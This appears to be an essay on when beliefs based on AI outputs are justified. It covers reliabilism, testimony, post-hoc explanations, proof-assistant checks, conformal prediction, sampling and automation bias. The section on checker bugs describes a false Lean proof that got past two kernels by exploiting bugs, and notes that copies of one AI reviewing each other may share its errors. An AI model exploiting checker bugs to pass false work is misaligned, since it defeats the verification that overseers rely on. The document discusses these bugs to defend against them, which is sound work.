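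Evidentialists also have to say what evidence a person has. A memory that would take years of therapy to recover presumably doesn't count. They could require evidence to be accessible, but Beddor argues that a mental state is accessible in this sense only if the person could justifiably believe she is in it. Evidentialists would then be using justification to explain justification. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) takes the more liberal view that radically different things can play the role of evidence. The test report itself might then count, as well as the doctor's experience of reading it.

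A bigger problem for internalist evidentialism is that a person can meet its standard while being wrong most of the time. This could happen to the doctor whose managers falsely told her that staff had validated the classifier. Reliabilists think this kind of justification has too little to do with truth to be worth caring about.

People often combine the two standards. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a reliabilist position in a footnote to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, writing that AI systems can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, provided they reliably track it. But their main proposal is that trustworthy systems must have *demonstrable* competence. A reliable but untested system could therefore produce justified outputs without qualifying as trustworthy.

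### Two senses of "internal"

Internalists about justification care about what is internal to the believer, meaning the reasons she can access, whereas engineers who look inside a model examine what is internal to the algorithm. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) pairs internalism with models that people can read directly. Access to one's own reasons and access to a model's workings can each occur without the other, though the pairing is natural because a readable model gives its user access to its reasoning.

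Suppose a clinic uses the rule "report pneumonia if the patient is over 60 and has a fever". A nurse can follow every step and still have no reason to think the rule is usually right. At another clinic, a nurse uses a network that nobody can follow, but she has read that it was right on 970 of 1,000 local scans. This gives her an excellent accessible reason to believe its labels. Transparency is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for internalist justification. Internalists object when a user has no evidence that the model is reliable, but they have no special reason to object to opaque models.

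A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. It might highlight the part of a scan that most influenced the label, or approximate the model with a simpler one. Such explanations give the doctor something accessible. She can say that the classifier reported pneumonia because of haze in the left lung. This is a good reason to believe the label only if the explanation correctly identifies what the classifier used and haze is a good sign of pneumonia at her hospital.

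Both conditions can fail. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, notes that if the original model remains opaque, nobody can guarantee that the explanation represents how the model reached its result. Oh cites work by Bilodeau and colleagues proving that widely used methods for identifying influential features can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer a network's behaviour. At a hospital with many heart failure patients, even an accurate explanation that mentions haze gives the doctor little help.

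Oh nevertheless defends post-hoc explanation methods in science. Many useful scientific models are simplifications, and researchers can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it empirically. This is a good defence for a biologist who goes on to run the experiment, but the doctor has to decide what to believe about one patient and usually has no such experiment to run.

She could still learn how useful an explanation is. Suppose 67.9 percent of the classifier's labels are correct at her hospital, and the highlight falls on the lungs for 90 percent of correct labels and 85 percent of wrong ones. A highlight on the lungs then raises the chance that the label is correct only to 69 percent. If the highlight fell on the lungs for just 30 percent of wrong labels, seeing it there would raise the chance to 86 percent, and seeing it elsewhere would lower the chance to 23 percent. The explanations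 would then be very useful, especially as defeaters. But finding these percentages requires confirming the correct readings for a sample of scans, which also measures the classifier's accuracy.

### Is an output testimony or an instrument reading?

We often believe what strangers tell us, such as directions to the station, without checking whether they are reliable. *Anti-reductionists* about testimony think we may do this as long as we have no reason for doubt. *Reductionists* think we need positive reasons, such as experience of how often people are right about these things. If a model's output is testimony and the anti-reductionists are right, a user without evidence of reliability might be entitled to believe it by default.

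Ernest Sosa's account of instruments is stricter. The instrument must be reliable, and the user must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is, from past results or what other people have told her. Sosa doesn't require such a basis for our senses, which he calls a gift of evolution. On this account, the man with the scan isn't justified, because he has no basis for assuming that the website works.

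In *Computational Beliefs*, Grindrod (2019) groups beliefs from machine learning with beliefs from instruments, and argues that they can be justified when there are no defeaters. In one example, a German train conductor calls a traveller a "dummkopf", and the traveller learns from Google Translate that this means "idiot". In another, a driver changes her route because Google Maps reports a traffic jam. Both beliefs seem justified. But most people who use such services have found them right many times before, so the examples don't show that a user without that experience would be justified.

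Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, thinks that chatbots fit neither theories of testimony, which assume a human speaker, nor theories of instruments, which deal with signs such as a gauge's needle and neglect the content of sentences. Freiman therefore proposes a new category, *technology-based beliefs*. The contrast with instruments seems too sharp, since doctors treat the classifier's output "pneumonia" much like a gauge reading, even though it is a word. The new category also doesn't help decide whether users may accept outputs by default. As Iizuka (2024) complains in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Freiman gives no substantive conditions under which technology-based beliefs are justified.

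Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the user treats the output. A user who takes the output at face value treats the model as a testifier, while one who interprets it, as we interpret a clock we know runs slightly fast, treats the model as an instrument. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" and concludes only that pneumonia is fairly likely is treating the model as an instrument. This seems the most useful of the three distinctions because it depends on something the doctor can change.

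Iizuka also shows how a user's judgement could make up for an unreliable source. Suppose a chatbot's statements are true with probability *a*, and the user correctly recognises each as true or false with probability *b*, believing only those she thinks are true. The share of her beliefs that are true is then

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.9, this is about 93 percent. If *b* is also 0.6, it is only 69 percent. Iizuka warns that nobody knows how large *b* is. We learned to spot falsehoods in what people say, and the signs we rely on may be missing when a chatbot is wrong.

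Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that some of the usual signs of reliability are missing. People who write like physicists tend to know some physics, but a chatbot can write in an expert's style whether or not its answer is correct, so its style is poor evidence. Magnus also argues that a chatbot can never be an authority because it models discourse, not the world. That argument is much less convincing now. In the test by Chandra and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the unpublished physics problems, which is a good reason to believe its answers to similar ones. But a user can't tell how reliable it is from the way its answers read, so she needs the test results.

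The case for default acceptance is therefore weaker for models than for people. When we ask a stranger for directions, we know a good deal about what people in general can do, why they might lie and what consequences they face for lying. We know much less about an unfamiliar model, and our experience with one model may not apply to another. A doctor whose hospital has installed a classifier has some evidence that it works, because the managers implied as much by installing it. But their testimony is only as good as their reasons for buying the software.

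### Trust in science

Koskinen argues that this dependence on people breaks down in science. There is too much modern research for anyone to check all of it, so scientists have to depend on colleagues whose work they can't evaluate. Many social epistemologists think such dependence requires trust as well as reliance, because a colleague could cheat or be careless. Only agents who can answer for what they do are suitable for this kind of trust.

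Instruments used to fit this account easily. A biologist may not know how her microscope works, but she can trust someone who does to have built it properly. Nobody fully understands how an essentially opaque model works, so according to Koskinen nobody can take full responsibility for it, and the scientist relies on it blindly. Koskinen thinks computational reliabilism describes current practice well but leaves out this problem, because Durán and Formanek discuss only whether a process is reliable and not who is accountable for it.

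One possible solution is to treat the scientist and the model together as an *extended agent* who can be responsible for the result. Palermos and Pritchard's version requires the scientist to be able to monitor the instrument's workings, which Koskinen thinks opacity rules out. Andy Clark drops this requirement, but then the scientist has to answer for a process she can't follow.

Koskinen's argument requires that people can take responsibility for an instrument only if they understand how it works, which seems too strong. Koskinen accepts that researchers' own thinking isn't fully transparent to them, yet we still hold them responsible for their results. A laboratory could similarly take responsibility for testing a model, publishing its error rate and withdrawing it if it failed. Koskinen could reply that a model may contain value choices that nobody knowingly made, such as how to balance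 misses against false alarms. But people can measure how often a model makes each kind of error and decide whether the balance is acceptable.

At the new hospital, however, nobody has done any of this. The doctor has no accountable person she can trust about the classifier's accuracy on her patients, and that would still be true if the classifier were a simple rule that everyone understood.

### Reliable answers without reasons

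Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, combines internalism and reliabilism. On this view, language models increasingly meet reliabilist standards but have no *reflective* justification, which requires access to the reasons for a belief. For example, a person can use the Pythagorean theorem because it has always worked or because she understands a proof of it. Hila thinks only such understanding produces knowledge, and that a society can rely on theorems it doesn't understand only because some of its members do. If people hand over the work of understanding to language models, they may stop maintaining the standards that made the information reliable.

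The worry about society is reasonable, but Hila's description of the models is out of date. Hila holds that they transmit information whose basis people have already established. In Chandra and colleagues' test, however, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered several problems that the experts who supplied them had got wrong.

Whether a model has reflective justification is also a separate question from whether its user does. A student who gets a proof of the Pythagorean theorem from a chatbot and checks every line has the same reasons as a student who learned it from a teacher, however reliable the chatbot is. Hila's conditions also allow her to reflect on the chatbot's reliability instead if she can't evaluate the proof directly. The doctor at the new hospital can't do either, because the classifier's label comes with no argument to check and she has no local results from which to judge its reliability.

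## Checking, abstaining and sampling during use

The doctor can't tell from a bare label how reliable the classifier is, but her hospital can change how she comes to believe its labels. If she believes a label only after a second test has confirmed it, her belief comes from a longer process that includes that test. This process can be reliable enough to justify her belief even if the classifier alone isn't, and staff can sometimes know that the process is reliable enough without knowing how reliable the classifier is in deployment.

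### How much a checker adds

A checker is anything that accepts some of a model's outputs and rejects the rest, such as a laboratory test, a second reader or a program. Let *a* be the share of the model's outputs that are true in deployment, *t* the probability that the checker accepts a true output, and *w* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A share *at* of all outputs is then true and accepted, and a share (1 − *a*)*w* is wrong and accepted, so

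P(true | accepted) = at / (at + (1 − a)w)

The table gives this probability for a checker that accepts 95 percent of true outputs.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong outputs pass with probability 0.001 | Wrong outputs pass with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.996 | 0.70 |
| 2% | 0.95 | 0.16 |

If the model's accuracy falls tenfold, a user with the strict checker mostly gets fewer answers, because the checker accepts about 2 percent of outputs instead of 19 percent. The outputs it accepts are almost as reliable as before. With the lax checker, most accepted outputs are then false.

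Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is true by *t*/*w*, which is 950 for the strict checker and 9.5 for the lax one. For 90 percent of accepted outputs to be true, the model has to be right in just under 1 percent of cases with the strict checker and about 49 percent with the lax one. A user with the strict checker therefore needs to know very little about the model.

She can bound the error rate among accepted outputs even without knowing the model's accuracy, *a*. If the checker accepts a share *r* of all outputs and a share *w* of wrong ones, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is (1 − *a*)*w*/*r*, which can't be more than *w*/*r*. She can measure *r* without labels. If a checker accepts 2 percent of all outputs and at most one in 1,000 wrong ones, then at most 5 percent of what it accepts is wrong. This is consistent with the impossibility results, because someone still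 has to establish *w*, which depends on which answers are correct.

The value of *w* also has to be specific to the model being checked. A checker that catches nearly all of one model's mistakes may miss most of another's, especially if the checker and the second model learned from the same data.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a wrong answer passes the checker. If a model has no chance of answering a question correctly, every answer that passes is wrong. The strict checker passes a single wrong answer with probability 0.001, but if the model makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

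### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the strictest checkers. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or models write proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if language models "hallucinate nonsense" when they write such proofs, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and force the model to try again. Since each retry gives an invalid proof another chance to pass, this requires *w* to be very close to zero, which it probably is for ordinary mistakes in a proof.

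In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the problem 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Under the hypothesis, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, there is a number c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). OpenAI's paper gives a faster algorithm, with a Lean proof. People can believe the result without knowing how often the model's attempts at open problems succeed, and a success rate of one in fifty would not undermine that belief.

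The kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem written in the file. It can't check that this is the theorem people had in mind. In OpenAI's case the two differ slightly. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares the running times:

- In the paper: 2^O(n log log n / √log n)
- In the Lean proof: 2^O(n (log log n)² / √log n)

The Lean bound is weaker but still enough to refute the hypothesis. Either exponent divided by *n* tends to zero as *n* grows, so both algorithms eventually run faster than 2^(cn) for every positive c. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. A reader can therefore rely on the kernel for the belief that the hypothesis is false, but belief in the sharper running time depends on the written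 argument.

A third belief people might take from the result, that computers can now solve 3-SAT faster in practice, would have no support. Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind the main theorem searches every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

According to Novaknown, AI models both wrote Anthropic's Lean proof and compared it with the printed one. This doesn't weaken the kernel's check of the steps, but using a second copy of a model is not a reliable way to catch the first copy's misreading of a definition, since both may make the same error. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that people could read it. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has read both companies' formal statements by hand, but without comparing them with the papers. Both Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical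 machine, while the papers are about an ordinary computer. In November another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, reported machine checks that connect the two, though some of the steps were still in prose.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a Lean check may offer no confidence in the written proof. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the translation, so it can change the argument. They show that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem.

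This is a good reason not to treat the Lean check as a check of the paper. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. If the formal statement is faithful, any valid proof of it establishes the theorem, even one that the paper never mentions. The impossibility result is about translating every possible text, which is much harder than reading one short statement to judge whether it is faithful, as a mathematician would do here.

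Reading definitions is still slow. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, reports that definitions and theorem statements were the main human bottleneck in formalising a paper with Claude, because people had to audit each line and Claude's first versions were hard to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files prove. This was one small site, but the same failure could plausibly happen elsewhere, since kernels check proofs and not what a web page says about them.

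There is less evidence than one might expect about how much Lean code improves published results. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45 percent of them came with some Lean code. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. If Lean made no difference, the chance that all three would come from the papers without it is about one in six, and higher if the three share the error. Xena recommends some tests to run before relying on AI-generated Lean code, and notes that for many of these papers nobody has run them systematically.

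### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

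In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compares using one to towing a spare car that breaks down too. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two distinct bugs, and that the method works if people keep both programs up to date. De Moura seems to be right about this case, because nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug. The usual argument for a second checker is that if two programs each fail independently once in a thousand cases, both will fail only once in a million. But that argument doesn't apply to a proof built to get past both. The probability *w* depends on whether the proof's author is making honest mistakes or looking for bugs to exploit.

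Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Even so, he supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche, a Lean kernel with a proof that it is consistent. When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians rechecked it with con-leche.

Users must still trust something, though less than before. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that con-leche could still fail because of bugs in the compiler or the runtime, so Breitner also had AI translate it into another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to occur. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Someone who trusts con-leche because of that proof is therefore already relying on another kernel, which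 is close to what Alston called epistemic circularity.

### Proofs about software

Anthropic and its partner Theorem have applied the same method to ordinary programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned each of 239 such tests into a mathematical statement that the program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked them.

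Unlike a test score, a proof of this kind covers every input up to the size limit, so a change in how often users supply each input can't weaken it. But the proofs are about a model of a RISC-V chip running Linux, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, so they don't cover a library that runs with several threads on a different chip. They also don't guarantee correct output, so an image library could get every colour wrong without ever crashing.

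Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to say which properties of a piece of software have been verified instead of calling it "formally verified". He approves of proofs about compiled code because they remove the need to trust the compiler, but notes that the descriptions of the chip and of Linux could be wrong. A case from cryptography supports him. In 2025 Succinct announced a project to verify the correctness of all the core chips in one of its systems. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, says the work gave certain parts of the system strong security properties, but also describes gaps that were found only later.

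None of this can help the doctor directly. Nobody knows how to state formally what it means for a scan to show pneumonia, so no kernel can check the classifier's labels. Her checkers are laboratory tests and other doctors, and their *w* is far above 0.001.

### Abstaining

A hospital without a good checker can have the classifier label fewer scans. In *selective prediction*, a model gives a label only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the other cases to a person. Developers choose the threshold using cases with known answers.

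At the new hospital the classifier was wrong on 146 of 1,000 scans. Suppose the 200 scans on which it was least confident include 110 of those mistakes. If it abstains on these 200, it makes 36 mistakes on the remaining 800, and its accuracy on the scans it labels rises from 85.4 to 95.5 percent.

Abstaining when confidence is low works only if low confidence goes with error where people use the model. The classifier may be unable to distinguish haze caused by heart failure from pneumonia, in which case it will be confidently wrong. At the hospital with many heart failure patients, it made 321 mistakes on 1,000 scans. If abstaining on 200 scans still removes only 110 of those mistakes, 211 remain among the other 800 scans, and accuracy on those is 73.6 percent.

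*Conformal prediction* replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. The hospital needs a calibration sample, say 99 scans with correct readings. It scores each scan as 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the correct label. For a 90 percent guarantee, it takes the 90th smallest score, perhaps 0.7. The set for a new scan then includes every label with a score of at most 0.7, meaning a confidence of at least 0.3. A scan with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 gets one label, and a scan with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both, which amounts to abstaining.

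To prove this, suppose the 100 scans, 99 old and one new, are *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The new scan's score for its correct label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ties aside). The set leaves out the correct label only if that score exceeds the 90th smallest of the other 99. Its rank must then be above 90, which has a probability of 10 percent. In general, with *n* calibration cases and an allowed miss rate α, the cutoff is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The proof works regardless of how the model works or how good it is, although a poor model produces many sets with both labels.

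The guarantee is an average over all patients and applies to sets of labels, so a belief based on a single-label set can be less reliable than the guaranteed rate. Suppose half of 1,000 scans get both labels. Those 500 sets always contain the correct label, so all 100 misses permitted by a 90 percent guarantee could fall among the other 500. A doctor who believes the label whenever there is only one would then be right 80 percent of the time.

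Scans from two hospitals are not exchangeable if the hospitals differ, so calibration at the test hospital guarantees nothing at the new one. Some of the guarantee can survive:

- If only the mix of patients has changed, and staff know how much more common each kind of scan has become, they can weight the calibration scores accordingly and keep the 90 percent.
- If 40 percent of patients are children, whom nobody included in the calibration, and the rest are as before, the sets contain the correct label for at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 percent of all patients.
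- If staff learn the correct reading after each case, they can adjust the allowed miss rate as they go.

For the last of these, let *e* be 1 if the latest set missed and 0 if it didn't. The staff replace α with α + γ(0.1 − *e*), where γ is a small step size, so each miss makes the next sets larger. If they start at α = 0.1 with γ = 0.05, the share of misses over 1,000 cases will be within 1.9 points of 10 percent, no matter how the patients change. But the procedure can achieve this by returning both labels for most patients, and then the doctor can rarely conclude which label is correct.

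### When language models decline

A language model abstains when it answers "I don't know". AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do this. The test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guesses instead of abstaining.

The rate is easily mistaken for the share of a model's answers that are false. If a model answers a share *c* of all questions correctly and has a hallucination rate *h*, the share of its answers that are true is

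c / (c + h(1 − c))

If a model knows 80 percent of the answers and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the rest, 87 percent of the answers it gives are true. If another knows 40 percent and guesses wrongly on only 11 percent of the rest, 86 percent of its answers are true. A reliabilist will want this share of true answers, which can't be worked out from the hallucination rate (59 or 11 percent here) alone. The hallucination rate does show how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer, which matters when someone's questions are harder than those in the test. If both models knew only 10 percent of the answers and their hallucination rates stayed the same, 16 percent of the first model's answers would be true, compared with 50 percent of the second's.

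### Sampling

Staff can also measure reliability directly. They pick outputs at random from actual use, establish the correct answers and count the mistakes. Suppose they check 300 and find none. By the same reasoning as for an unbroken run of past successes, the chance of this is below 5 percent whenever the true error rate is more than

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

So they can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most about 1 percent. To lower the bound to 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

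Like the margin from 1,000 local scans, this bound requires assumptions only about the sampling and the labels, not about how the hospitals differ. Cases that doctors sent in because they looked interesting can't replace a random sample. If whoever checks the labels notices only 80 percent of mistakes, the bound rises to about 1.2 percent. If only 12 of the 300 patients are children, the error rate for children could be as high as 22 percent.

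The hospital can make the sample part of the process by letting doctors rely on a classifier only if it makes no mistakes in 300 sampled cases. Suppose half of all newly installed classifiers have an error rate of 0.5 percent and the other half 10 percent. A good classifier would pass 22 percent of the time and a bad one almost never, so nearly all the classifiers in use would be good. The rule would also reject most of the good classifiers, and to keep more of them the hospital could use a larger sample and allow a few mistakes.

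Staff who don't know their checker's *w* can also measure the reliability of the whole process by sampling the outputs the checker has accepted.

### Late labels and drift

A sample describes the period it came from, which is a problem when labels come late, as they do for loans. The labels that arrive early contain too many defaults, because a borrower who defaults in the third month is labelled long before one who repays in full. Applicants the bank turned down never get a label unless it lends to a few of them at random.

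In the meantime, engineers can monitor the inputs and outputs for *drift*, meaning gradual or sudden change. If the share of scans labelled "pneumonia" doubles in a week, something has changed. This monitoring takes little effort, but it raises alarms over harmless changes such as a flu season and misses cases where scans look the same but indicate something different.

Labelled cases are better, though slow. Suppose staff confirm the correct labels for ten random scans a week and raise an alarm if they find ten or more mistakes in the 100 scans checked over ten weeks. If the error rate stays at 5.6 percent, the chance of a false alarm in any ten-week period is about 5 percent. If it has risen to 14.6 percent, they have a 93 percent chance of noticing within ten weeks. By then, a hospital that takes 1,000 scans a week has about 900 more wrong labels than it would have had at the old rate.

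### Reviewers who defer

Many institutions have a person check the model's outputs. At the hospital with many heart failure patients, the classifier is right 67.9 percent of the time. Suppose doctors there review every label, accepting 95 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. About 95 percent of the labels they accept are then correct, so even a mediocre classifier can be part of a reliable process.

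But people who see a machine's answer first tend to go along with it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Suppose the doctors accept half of the labels without really looking and review the other half as before. They now accept 97.5 percent of correct labels and 55 percent of wrong ones, and only 79 percent of the labels they accept are true. If they accept every label without looking, the figure is 67.9 percent, the same as with no review. A better classifier can make this worse, because a doctor who has just seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one.

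The hospital can find out how carefully its doctors check the classifier's labels by inserting some that it knows are wrong. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto baggage inspectors' screens. The planted mistakes have to resemble the classifier's real ones, or the doctors will catch the planted ones and still miss the heart failure patients. It also helps if doctors write down their own reading before they see the label, though this uses up most of the time the classifier was supposed to save.
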